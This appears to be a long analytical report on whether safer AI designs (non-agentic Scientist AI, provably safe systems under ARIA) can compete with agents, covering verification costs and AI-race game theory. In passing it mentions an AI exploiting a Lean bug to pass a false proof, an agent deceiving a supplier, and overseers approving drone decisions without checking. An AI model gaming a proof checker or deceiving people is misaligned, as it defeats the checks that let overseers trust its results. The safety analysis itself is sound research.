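Bengio and colleagues argue in their 2025 proposal that science does not need AI agents. They describe research as a cycle in which the Scientist AI uses the data to assign a probability to each of several competing theories, then suggests experiments that would help tell them apart. People run or simulate the experiments, and the results go into the data for the next round.

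The system ranks experiments by information gain, which is the amount by which a result should reduce uncertainty about the theories. Suppose two theories are equally likely. In experiment 1, one theory gives a positive result a 90 percent chance and the other gives it 10 percent. In experiment 2, the chances are 60 and 40 percent. For a symmetrical case like this, the expected gain in bits is

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*),

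where *p* is the higher of the two chances. Experiment 1 gives about 0.53 bits and experiment 2 about 0.03, so the first is about 18 times as informative. Choosing it takes only the probabilities that a predictor supplies. The system doesn't need to want either theory to be true.

Real research offers too many possible experiments to score one by one, so the proposal is to train a generator to suggest informative ones more often. This training can use simulated experiments. The system picks a candidate experiment, draws a theory from those it considers plausible, and predicts the result as if that theory were true. From many such simulated results, another network learns to estimate how informative an experiment will be. A guardrail screens out dangerous or unethical experiments before anyone runs them.

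This is a good answer to the claim that only an agent can choose experiments. It does not address how much the people who run the experiments slow the work, which depends heavily on the field. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution takes almost no time or money, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. If an experiment takes two weeks, waiting ten minutes for a person to approve it adds about 0.05 percent to the time.

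Automated laboratories could change this. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes systems that form hypotheses, design and run experiments, process the results and start again, though it calls progress so far "early shoots". If such a laboratory finished an experiment in ten minutes, a ten-minute wait for human approval would double the time. Approval would then begin to slow biology as it slows software, and the pressure to remove the person would grow.

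The 2026 paper addresses the objection that a non-agentic system "would be outcompeted" because it could not explore or use tools. Bengio and colleagues reply that ordinary code around the Predictor, which they call the scaffold, can search the web, query databases and run programs. They allow tools only to make the current answer more accurate, and they require new documents to go through the relabelling step before the Predictor sees them. If a trained component chooses the tools, its success must be measured by how much it improves prediction, not by some effect on the world.

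These rules would recover much of what a pure tool loses. A scaffold could run the test that separates two faulty functions and return the result to the Predictor within seconds. But a scaffold that also installed patches would be an agent, so the design can regain the ability to act only by adding parts that its safety theorem doesn't cover.

Training the Predictor may not be especially expensive. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that the approach only requires changing the training objective and how developers process the data. Developers could presumably keep much of their existing equipment and methods. Answers that use the Explainer would take more computing than a single quick estimate, because the system averages over several lines of reasoning. However, current reasoning models also use extra computing on hard questions.

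No published result yet shows how well a Scientist AI performs. LawZero's research page gives no score for one on forecasting, science or software. The experiments it describes test whether models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, all built by other developers, can detect interference with their internal activity, which matters for safety but has little to do with competitiveness. The 2026 paper lists experimental checks of several main assumptions as future work. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional article from November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. For now, the case that non-agentic science can compete rests on the design and on what other predictors have done.

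### Where acting is the product

That support is strongest in forecasting. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2025) introduced a test called BrainBench, on which language models predicted the outcomes of experiments better than neuroscientists did, without running any experiments. A model tuned on the neuroscience literature did better still. Such forecasts are useful because, as *SciPredict* points out, laboratories have to decide which experiments deserve costly physical tests. Bengio and colleagues' best-known example of science without an agent is predicting how proteins fold.

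AI that does not act on its own also seems to lose little performance in generating hypotheses, though the evidence is thinner. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a study in which 35 laboratories let 936 agents do research for twelve weeks. People chose the topics and budgets and left the code and papers to the agents. The agents reliably checked claims when they could run the code, but they produced few new ideas. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Acting seems to have helped the agents find errors more than think of new ideas. The study did not include non-agentic systems, so it can't show that a predictor would have had more ideas.

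In mathematics and program search, Zitnik notes, methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. A person who spent ten minutes on each of a million candidates would need 19 years of uninterrupted work. But a proof checker can do that job, and a candidate proof has no effect outside the computer until someone uses it. A scaffold could therefore generate and check candidates quickly without giving the system much power over the world. A ban on all automatic action would greatly reduce performance here, but a ban on only unsupervised action in the outside world might reduce it little.

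For other jobs, customers pay for the system to act. A human trader can't act in time on advice about which share to buy in the next few microseconds, and a passenger who wants a self-driving car gains little from better directions. Software maintenance is moving into this group as agents take on longer tasks. In Branwen's military example, the US Air Force had trouble finding enough pilots to oversee its drones, and there were signs that operational pressure was leading the overseers to approve decisions without really checking them. Branwen grants that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

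LawZero's plan to start with a guardrail fits this division because a guardrail's product is a prediction, though the market for it is uncertain. A company that sells forecasts or research advice might switch to Scientist AI and lose little. A company that sells finished work would have to hire people to carry out the steps, or its customers would have to if it sold them only advice. Either way, they would again be paying for labour they wanted AI to replace.

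## The cost of proving that an AI system is safe

Safeguarded AI and provably safe systems let an AI act, so their users don't have to hire people to carry out its advice. But someone has to prove that the AI is safe. To do that, they have to model the part of the world the AI will affect, specify what counts as safe, find a proof, and limit the AI to behaviour that a proof can cover. In 2026, AI made finding proofs far cheaper. Whether this makes these systems competitive depends on how much the other three steps cost and on what the same AI can do without a proof.

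### From a power grid to a proof

A toy version of the electricity-grid example shows how the costs arise. A grid has to hold its frequency close to a fixed value. Let *x* be the deviation from that value, and suppose that in the engineers' model a controller removes a fifth of any deviation each second:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = 0.8 *x*ₜ.

The specification requires that the size of the deviation never grow. The proof uses the square of the deviation, *V* = *x*². After one second, *V* becomes (0.8*x*)² = 0.64*V*, which is never larger than before, so one line of algebra covers infinitely many starting deviations. Engineers call *V* a Lyapunov function. ARIA's 2026 thesis gives such functions as the standard example of a certificate that is hard to find but easy to check.

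The guarantee depends on the figure 0.8 being accurate. If the deviation grew by 5 percent a second on a hot day with several power stations offline, the grid would fail even though the algebra was correct. Modelling the grid therefore includes finding out how it behaves in rare conditions. Dalrymple wanted teams of people to audit the models, because every later proof depends on them. ARIA reports that in one of its projects, on drug supply chains, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in the industry and built mathematical models of the industry's processes.

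Dalrymple chose his first applications to limit the work needed to prove a system safe. He looked for fields that scientists already understood and could measure, where small errors in the starting data would not ruin a forecast and the difficulty came mainly from the number of parts in the system. Much of what people want from a general-purpose agent, such as negotiating a contract or giving advice, does not fit that description.

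His example of a specification allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone suffers harm that would not have occurred if the AI controller had done nothing. If a storm cuts off a hospital whatever the controller does, the resulting injuries don't count, but they do if the controller cuts off the hospital to save the rest of the network. Some unknowns, such as the weather, have probabilities, but others, such as a saboteur's plans, may not. For these, the strongest kind of proof has to cover the worst case.

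Applying even this short rule requires difficult decisions. If the baseline is a controller that does nothing, the grid may collapse and injure many people. Few people would then have escaped harm without the AI, so a poor controller could pass. The designers might need to compare the AI with the present human operators instead. They also have to decide what the 1 in 10,000 applies to. If it limits each resident's risk over a year, a city of a million people could expect up to 100 such injuries a year. If it limits the risk that the controller injures anyone at all in a year, the city could expect such injuries in up to one year in 10,000.

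The last cost is lost performance. Dalrymple planned to pair a high-performing controller with a more cautious backup, which would take over whenever the checker could not verify the main one. If the main controller is worth *h* a year, the backup is worth *b*, and the backup runs for a share *s* of the time, the average value is

(1 − *s*) × *h* + *s* × *b*.

With made-up values of £100 million for *h* and £40 million for *b*, the pair is worth £94 million a year if the backup runs 10 percent of the time and £70 million if it runs half the time.

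### Proofs written by people

The best-known record of how much work proofs used to take comes from seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program may do. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, report that seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, which took two person-years to design and write. Proving that the code meets its specification took another 11 person-years and about 480,000 lines of proof, or 48 for each line of code. The team spent a further nine person-years on its tools. ARIA gives a higher figure, about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines. On either count, the method made sense only for small programs that a lot else depends on.

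The proven kernel was also slightly slower. Sending a message between programs took 227 processor cycles, against 206 on a competing unproven kernel. Fisher and colleagues do not think proven code has to be slow. Programmers speed up software by adding shortcuts for common cases, and each shortcut needs more proof, so researchers stopped adding them once the kernel was fast enough. In software, then, proofs that take less work should also let developers give up less performance.

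The specification also affected how much work a proof took. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates code written by people into machine instructions, and it has been proved correct. Fisher and colleagues count three person-years of work on it, though ARIA says six. A compiler is correct if the translated program does what the original did. Nobody can describe correct behaviour for a kernel so briefly, and Fisher and colleagues suggest that this is one reason seL4 took longer.

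When researchers ran random programs through various C compilers, they found 325 bugs, a few of them in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in an unverified part of the compiler and in its model of the hardware. The researchers used about six years of computer time testing CompCert, and in its middle stages they found no faults of the kind they had found in every other compiler.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested mathematically verified software on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). Professional hackers first had six weeks with each vehicle and its source code. They found serious weaknesses in every one and could take over a small quadcopter in flight. Researchers then rebuilt much of the quadcopter's software using formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking programs. The hackers had another six weeks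 and could not break into it.

For the next, harder test, the researchers put seL4 on the quadcopter's mission computer and prepared a Boeing helicopter, large enough to carry two pilots, in a similar way. They gave the hackers full control of the part of the computer that ran unproven camera software. While the quadcopter was flying, the hackers destroyed the camera software but could not reach the flight controls. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in how the aircraft handled.

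HACMS showed that proofs could help protect working aircraft from skilled attackers, but only against a limited set of dangers. For example, the researchers proved that the quadcopter would ignore commands from anyone without the right credentials. They assumed that the hardware worked and that attackers could not touch it. Someone could still jam the radio. The researchers had no proof that the aircraft would never hit anyone. The closest they came was a later safeguard to keep each aircraft inside a set area, which is an easy rule to write down.

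### Proofs written by AI

Because proofs are easy to check, developers can leave the search for them to AI. In August 2026, a team at the AI company Anthropic tried this on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how agents running its model Claude took 11 days to write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In a technical report, Anthropic adds that people sometimes commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics, and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

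DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab whose members helped build the project's platform, counts 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean, about 27 times as many lines as in the proof of seL4. The agents produced about six billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write. At an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, that would cost $150,000, roughly what a company might pay one engineer for a year.

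Two months later, Axiom Math released a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the building blocks of finite symmetries. Around 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which ran to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. The project also found a problem in a published argument. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, avoids the problem by using a different argument.

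Both projects had a human proof to follow, whereas a new piece of software has none. However, AI can also write proofs without one to follow. Of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45 percent came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). For software, ARIA cites a 2025 test of 12,504 specifications, in which language models had to write a program and prove it correct. They succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44 percent in a version of the popular language Rust, and 27 percent in Lean.

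AI-written proofs still need some outside checks. Xena notes that Lean itself has had a bug that could let a false proof through, and that an AI might exploit such a bug. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms and that the theorem proved was the same as the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library. The second check was simple because the theorem fits on one line and mathematicians agree on what it means.

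ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to test how well these methods work on production-grade software and hardware. The projects' aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA asks whether the methods could help secure critical systems in an effort as large as the one to fix computer dates before the year 2000.

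The call for proposals set out eight-week cycles. A team builds and verifies something for six weeks, hackers attack it for one, and the team spends the last week reviewing the result and choosing a new target. ARIA expected each team to have two to four people and, on average, up to £200,000 of computing per cycle. Four people for six weeks is less than half a person-year, while proving seL4 took 11 person-years, though the targets will differ. ARIA has reported no results from the eight projects so far. The earliest start date in the call was September 2026, and the finish date was November 2027.

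ARIA turned to cybersecurity after cancelling the machine-learning part of its original plan, and also dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems such as grids. It gave the speed of AI progress as the reason, not the difficulty of modelling. Still, software is the easiest to model, because an attacker who can only send data over a network has a limited set of moves, and engineers can in principle describe them all. ARIA excludes attacks that trick employees or tamper with equipment, and it pays for hackers because a specification may be incomplete even when the proof is correct.

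### Harm in a city

Suppose AI makes finding a proof 100 times cheaper and changes nothing else. The table compares two projects that each cost 100 units before the change. The shares are invented.

| Cost | Kernel, before | Kernel, after | City traffic controller, before | City traffic controller, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling the world | 5 | 5 | 45 | 45 |
| Writing the specification | 15 | 15 | 35 | 35 |
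| Finding the proof | 70 | 0.7 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Lost performance | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 30.7 | 100 | 90.1 |

The cost of the kernel falls by more than two thirds, and that of the traffic controller by about 10 percent. Modelling and specification make up a large share of the controller's cost because there is no agreed definition of harm in a city. Residents will disagree about whether the controller does harm if it delays an ambulance by 30 seconds so that thousands of commuters get home a minute sooner, or if it sends lorries past a school to clear a main road. Someone has to settle such cases before a proof can start, and ARIA funds social scientists to study how affected groups could do this.

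Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such difficulties rule out strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they had no such proof that the landing would succeed. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk. Removing every software fault would cut the failure rate only from 50 percent to about 40.

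Biology is even harder. Dickson argues that the only precise way to predict whether a new virus is harmful is to simulate it in a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require detailed measurements of it at the start. Google scientists produced 1.4 petabytes of data when they mapped one-millionth of a human brain, so a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

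Dickson also points out that a correct proof about a design does not show that the physical machine matches the design. Someone would have to inspect the machine, probably more than once, and AI companies may not agree to that. A person using a chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether the proof applies to the system that is answering. ARIA still lists this as an open problem in 2026. A buyer or regulator who wants to rely on a certificate therefore has to pay for inspections too, or trust the seller.

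One reader replied that Dickson had attacked a stronger claim than the proposals made. The proposals also included narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This guarantee is much easier to specify, since the machine could check each order against a list. But a list of known pathogens would miss the AI-designed virus in Tegmark and Omohundro's own example. Allowing only approved sequences would block the new virus, but it would also block researchers' harmless new designs. That restriction would avoid most of the modelling but greatly reduce the machine's performance.

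Omohundro replied to Dickson in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, agreeing with most of the specific points but drawing a different conclusion. He wrote that engineers do not need to verify every possible system, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. He added that physicists have a complete formal account of the laws behind everyday events, and that engineers already have tested models built on those laws. Another reader doubted that this would help much, arguing that nobody could use the basic laws alone to work out in detail how water freezes under pressure.

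A third reader, who likes proof-carrying code, raised probably the best objection. A programmer can prove that a program will never run two motors in opposite directions, because that concerns only the program. It is far harder to prove that the program's ordinary messages will never trigger an undiscovered bug in someone else's database, because the proof would have to cover all the other software on the internet that the program might affect. The difficulty therefore arises even within computing, where engineers could in principle know every detail, and it is greater in a physical setting such as a city.

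Omohundro then described the narrower aim of making infrastructure withstand attacks by AI. For example, engineers would prove that a system can't leak its secret keys. This aim is much closer to what HACMS achieved. He accepted that a hostile AI might hide outside the protected systems, and wrote that his intended end state requires all AIs to operate under a single proven infrastructure.

In his first reply to Dickson, Omohundro also passed on a forecast that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, which turned out to be right. But Dickson had already granted that AI would help with proofs. He doubted that it would help as much with models, measurements and specifications, and the 2026 proofs are little evidence either way. AI can draft a model of a power grid from papers and operating records, but people still have to audit the draft, and AI cannot get data on a rare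 kind of blackout that nobody has recorded.

### Cheaper proofs and stronger agents

The AI that finds proofs also writes ordinary software, so proven code may continue to take longer to produce than unproven code. Proving seL4 took 5.5 times as long as designing and writing it. That ratio stays the same if AI speeds up both jobs equally, but it rises to 55 if AI makes designing and writing 1,000 times faster and proving only 100 times faster. ARIA thinks something like this is happening, with agents writing code much faster than anyone can verify it.

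Buyers may care more about the delay than the ratio, though. If proving gets 100 times faster, a proof that took 11 person-years would take one person less than six weeks. A bank might wait that long for safer software, even if it would never wait 11 years.

In 2017, Fisher and colleagues expected that full proofs would always be too expensive for some industries, such as online entertainment, unless regulation, liability or insurance required them. Cheaper proofs and stronger attackers both weaken that prediction. ARIA notes that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 weaknesses in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and that a later Claude model found one that had been in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. As AI makes hacking easier, companies have more to gain from code without exploitable bugs, and some will buy it even if no law requires it.

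However, they would be buying proven software, which an unproven agent can write. For the Fermat proof, Anthropic used a general-purpose research model comparable to its Claude Fable 5.1. A developer can therefore get better proofs from the same progress that produces better agents, without giving up the agents. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to build verified tools, but argues that offering them in place of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

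Proven software could still make agents safer by containing them. In HACMS, seL4 kept hackers who fully controlled one section of the computer out of the rest, and it could contain an agent in the same way. This works well for an agent that only needs to run programs in a closed space. But an agent that orders supplies for a company has to send messages and spend money. Engineers can prove that it has no other way to reach the outside world and cannot exceed its budget, but it could still deceive a supplier in a permitted email.

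A proof about the agent's own behaviour would have to cover a neural network, whose workings nobody wrote by hand. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a method that extracts what a network has learned and turns it into ordinary code. In what he calls a toy example, his team applied it to a network that adds numbers, then proved that the extracted code gives the right sum for any numbers. If the method worked on larger networks, developers could replace some of them with proven programs. But addition, like Fermat's theorem, has an exact definition of success, and nobody has one for dealing fairly with suppliers. Cheaper proofs would therefore not help a safer rival take that work from the agent.

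## Choosing the safer design as a game between competitors

A developer that leaves profitable work to its rivals' agents will want to know whether the rivals might give it up too. Dalrymple quantified this problem in an appendix to his 2024 thesis for ARIA. In his model, two players (they could be companies or countries) each choose between a safe design and mainstream AI. A player that chooses the safe design uses superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees until the acute risk period is over. Both players choose once, at the same time, and each wants the highest expected payoff.

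He published the four payoffs for one set of parameters. Simple calculations from these parameters show how much trust the players need and how that changes if they disagree about the danger.

### The value that a safe design keeps

The payoffs run from 0 to 1. An accident is worth 0 to both players, and winning the race with mainstream AI is worth 1 if it causes no accident. A safe design is worth α, the share of mainstream AI's value that it keeps.

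Dalrymple assumes the loss is temporary. For the first *T* years, the safe design earns a fraction α₀ of what mainstream AI would earn. After that, the danger has passed and the player can use AI without the restrictions. He discounts future earnings at 5.33 percent a year, the US federal funds rate when he wrote, so a pound due in a year is worth γ = 1/1.0533 pounds today, or about 95 pence.

Suppose mainstream AI would earn the same amount every year for ever. The first *T* years then make up a share 1 − γᵀ of its present value, and all the later years make up γᵀ. The safe design keeps α₀ of the early share and the whole of the late share, so

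α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ.

For the situation after a successful programme, he used *T* = 10 years and α₀ = 16.9 percent. That makes γ¹⁰ about 0.595, and

α = 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595 ≈ 0.66.

About nine tenths of that 66 percent comes from the years after the restrictions end. If the restrictions never ended, α would equal α₀, and the safe design would keep only 16.9 percent.

### The four payoffs

The remaining parameters describe the race.

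| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance of an accident if a safe design wins | 0.6 percent |
| Chance of an accident if mainstream AI wins | 50 percent |
| Chance that a safe design beats a mainstream rival | 5 percent |
| Chance of beating a rival that made the same choice | 50 percent |
| Value the loser keeps if mainstream AI wins without an accident | 10 percent of the winner's |
| Value the loser keeps if a safe design wins without an accident | at least 99 percent of the winner's |

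If both players choose the safe design, an accident is unlikely and the loser does almost as well as the winner. Each expects

0.994 × 0.663 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.66.

A player that chooses the safe design against a mainstream rival will probably lose the race. It then gets a tenth of the full value if the rival avoids an accident:

0.05 × 0.994 × 0.663 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.08.

The mainstream rival in that race usually wins, with an even chance of an accident:

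0.95 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.99 × 0.663 ≈ 0.51.

If both choose mainstream AI, there is again an even chance of an accident, and either player may lose the race:

0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.28.

| A player's payoff | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Player chooses mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

A competitor does better with the safe design if its rival also chooses it (0.66 versus 0.51), but better with mainstream AI if its rival chooses that (0.28 versus 0.08). Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, mainstream AI would be the better choice whatever the rival did, even though both players would prefer to be safe together.

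A good safe design makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because a Stag Hunt has two Nash equilibria, meaning pairs of choices that neither player can improve on alone. In one, both players choose the safe design, as Dalrymple hoped. In the other, both stay with mainstream AI, as the leading developers do now, and a player that switched alone would lower its payoff from 0.28 to 0.08.

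Choosing the safe design gains a player 0.148 if the rival does the same and costs it 0.195 if the rival does not. If *q* is the probability that the rival chooses safe, the gain and the loss balance when

*q* × 0.148 = (1 − *q*) × 0.195,

which gives *q* ≈ 0.57. A player should choose the safe design only if it thinks the other is at least 57 percent likely to do so.

Public statements are weak evidence about *q*. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. A player in a Stag Hunt would have these preferences, but a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma also has a reason to claim them, because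 it gains if the claim persuades its rival to pause.

### Fifteen years and 5 percent

Dalrymple's limits for the safer path, under 15 years and over 5 percent of unconstrained AI's value, are round numbers. With his other parameters, the game is a Stag Hunt only if α is at least about 0.505, where joining a safe rival is worth as much as racing against it. At 15 years and 5 percent, α is 0.49, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. For a Stag Hunt, a path that yields 5 percent can take no more than about 14 years, and a 15-year path has to yield at least 8.6 percent.

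Dalrymple's chart of the model shows how people saw the safer path in 2024, how they might see it after a successful programme, and how it might actually turn out. The table adds the trust each case requires.

| Case | Years | Value along the way | α | Game | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception in 2024 | 30 | 3 percent | 0.23 | Deadlock | No level is enough |
| Exactly at the stated limits | 15 | 5 percent | 0.49 | Prisoner's Dilemma | No level is enough |
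| Perception after success | 13 | 6 percent | 0.54 | Stag Hunt | 87 percent |
| Reality after success | 10 | 16.9 percent | 0.66 | Stag Hunt | 57 percent |

Deadlock means that both players would rather both race than both be safe, so they have nothing to agree on. A successful programme would have moved them out of deadlock by producing the scientific consensus that ARIA wanted. But if they believed only that the path would take 13 years and yield 6 percent, each would still need to be 87 percent sure that the other would choose safety too.

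The length of the path matters much more than what the safer systems earn along the way. A path of 13 years or less gives a Stag Hunt even if they earn nothing until it ends. With a 10-year path, tripling the value along the way from 5 to about 15 percent lowers the necessary trust only from 66 percent to just under 60. Halving the path to five years, with the value at 16.9 percent, lowers the necessary trust to 40 percent. The AI-written proofs of 2026 might therefore help more by shortening the path than by making the safer products profitable, provided that modelling and specification don't delay it.

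### How dangerous the players think mainstream AI is

The 50 percent accident risk is not a forecast. Dalrymple chose it as the "minimally confident" value, because it lies halfway between certain disaster and certain safety and so can't be very far from either. Much depends on it. If *p* is the accident risk of mainstream AI, a player that races against a safe rival expects

0.95 × (1 − *p*) + 0.03,

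which equals the 0.66 from joint safety when *p* is about 34 percent. If the players believe the risk is lower than that, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and no amount of trust will make the safe design the better choice.

| Game | Accident risk at a 5.33 percent discount rate | Accident risk at a 1 percent discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Below 34 percent | Below 9 percent |
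| Stag Hunt | 34 to 93 percent | 9 to 90 percent |
| No conflict: safe is always better | Above 93 percent | Above 90 percent |

The discount rate matters because most of the safe design's value arrives late. At 1 percent, a rate that might suit a government planning for future generations, α rises to 92 percent and a much smaller danger justifies waiting. Investors in risky companies usually want returns above the federal funds rate. At discount rates between about 9.5 and 22.5 percent, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma even if the players put the accident risk at 50 percent, and at higher rates it is a Deadlock. A government and a company could therefore face different games even if they agreed on every fact about AI.

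Within the Stag Hunt range, the higher a player thinks the accident risk is, the less sure it needs to be that its rival will choose the safer design before choosing it too. At the original discount rate, a player that puts the risk at 40 percent needs to be 82 percent sure, while one that puts it at 70 percent needs to be only 23 percent sure.

The model also assumes that the players share the same estimate of the risk. Suppose one player thinks the risk is 50 percent and the other thinks it is 10 percent. Against a safe rival, the optimist expects a payoff of 0.89 from racing and 0.66 from also choosing the safe design, so it races. If the worried player knows this, its best reply is to race as well. The cooperative equilibrium therefore fails if one player is optimistic enough, however high the other player's estimate of the risk.

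Published risk estimates are mostly well below 34 percent, but they measure different events from the one in the model. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the median chance they gave of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. Taken at face value, 10 percent would make the game a Prisoner's Dilemma at the higher discount rate and a Stag Hunt at the lower one. But the researchers were estimating the overall risk from future AI, taking into account the safety measures they expected. The risk in the model assumes that mainstream AI wins a race to superhuman systems, and it covers any accident that destroys the value for both players. The time span also matters, because a steady risk of 4 percent a year adds up to about 34 percent over ten years.

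Other models produce a similar middle range. In the two-player game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two safe developers earn 59 points each. When a reckless developer faces a safe one, the reckless one earns 121.6 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the risk of disaster, and the safe one earns 5.4. Two reckless developers earn 68 × (1 − *p*) each. If developers must always be safe or always be reckless, recklessness is the only equilibrium when the risk is below 1 − 59/121.6, or 51.5 percent. Safety is the only equilibrium above 1 − 5.4/68, or 92.1 percent, and both are equilibria in between. A disaster in this game harms only the developer that took the risk, so the middle range doesn't depend on a shared catastrophe. The experiment's main finding is that falling behind drives unsafe development, which is a problem for a design whose users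 expect to fall behind.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that the size of the disaster has no effect on the race. The catastrophe appears in the same way in every player's payoff, so it cancels out when a player compares waiting with going ahead. The disagreement with Dalrymple is about whether one player's restraint changes the chance of disaster. In his model, restraint against a mainstream rival lowers that chance only from 50 to 47.5 percent, so the catastrophe nearly cancels out. Against a safe rival, restraint lowers it from 47.5 to 0.6 percent, so fear of disaster can hold a player back, but mostly when the other player is already holding back.

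At the other extreme, both sides may prefer a race if they believe the risk is very low and the gain from winning exceeds the loss from losing, as the author of the online post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* notes in a comment on it. This doesn't happen in the ARIA model with a 10-year path and the original discount rate. Even at zero risk, a race is worth only 0.55 to each player, because each has an even chance of losing and keeping only a tenth of the value.

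### More than two developers

Two-player models are still common. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the race as a series of interactions between the United States and China. But several companies build leading models, and a safe design may need all of them to adopt it.

Suppose one defector among five developers spoils the result for everyone, and the payoffs otherwise stay the same. Each developer then needs a 57 percent chance that all four others will comply. If the four decide independently, each must be about 87 percent likely to comply, because 0.87⁴ is about 0.57. If the developers believe the path will take 13 years and yield 6 percent, the figure is about 96 percent. Assuming independence probably makes the condition look too strict, since developers watch one another and some answer to the same government. If their decisions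 tend to match, the condition can be met even if each developer is somewhat less likely to comply.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among any number of teams. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity.

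If no team knows any capability, even its own, a team that lowers *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, where *n* is the number of teams, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*e* × *n*), or zero if μ is at least *e* × *n*. The table gives the results for μ = 2 and full enmity, *e* = 1, along with the two cases in which teams know more.

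| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 | 60 percent |
| Only their own | 33 percent | 67 percent |
| Everyone's | 42 percent | 67 percent |

Adding teams usually raises the danger. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters far more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

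The model supports the worry that two players are too few, and it also shows how much enmity matters. Enmity is 0.9 when the loser keeps 10 percent of the value, as when mainstream AI wins in the ARIA model, and 0.01 when the loser keeps 99 percent. With five teams, μ = 2 and no knowledge of capabilities, lowering enmity from 0.9 to 0.01 cuts the chance of disaster from 56 percent to zero.

### Sharing the gains

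The 99 percent figure is a political assumption. Dalrymple adopted it because he defined the safe design as multilateral, but proving a controller safe doesn't oblige its owner to share the profits. If the loser to a safe design kept less than about 49 percent of the winner's value, Dalrymple's game would become a Prisoner's Dilemma, and rivals would need an agreement on sharing as well as a safe design.

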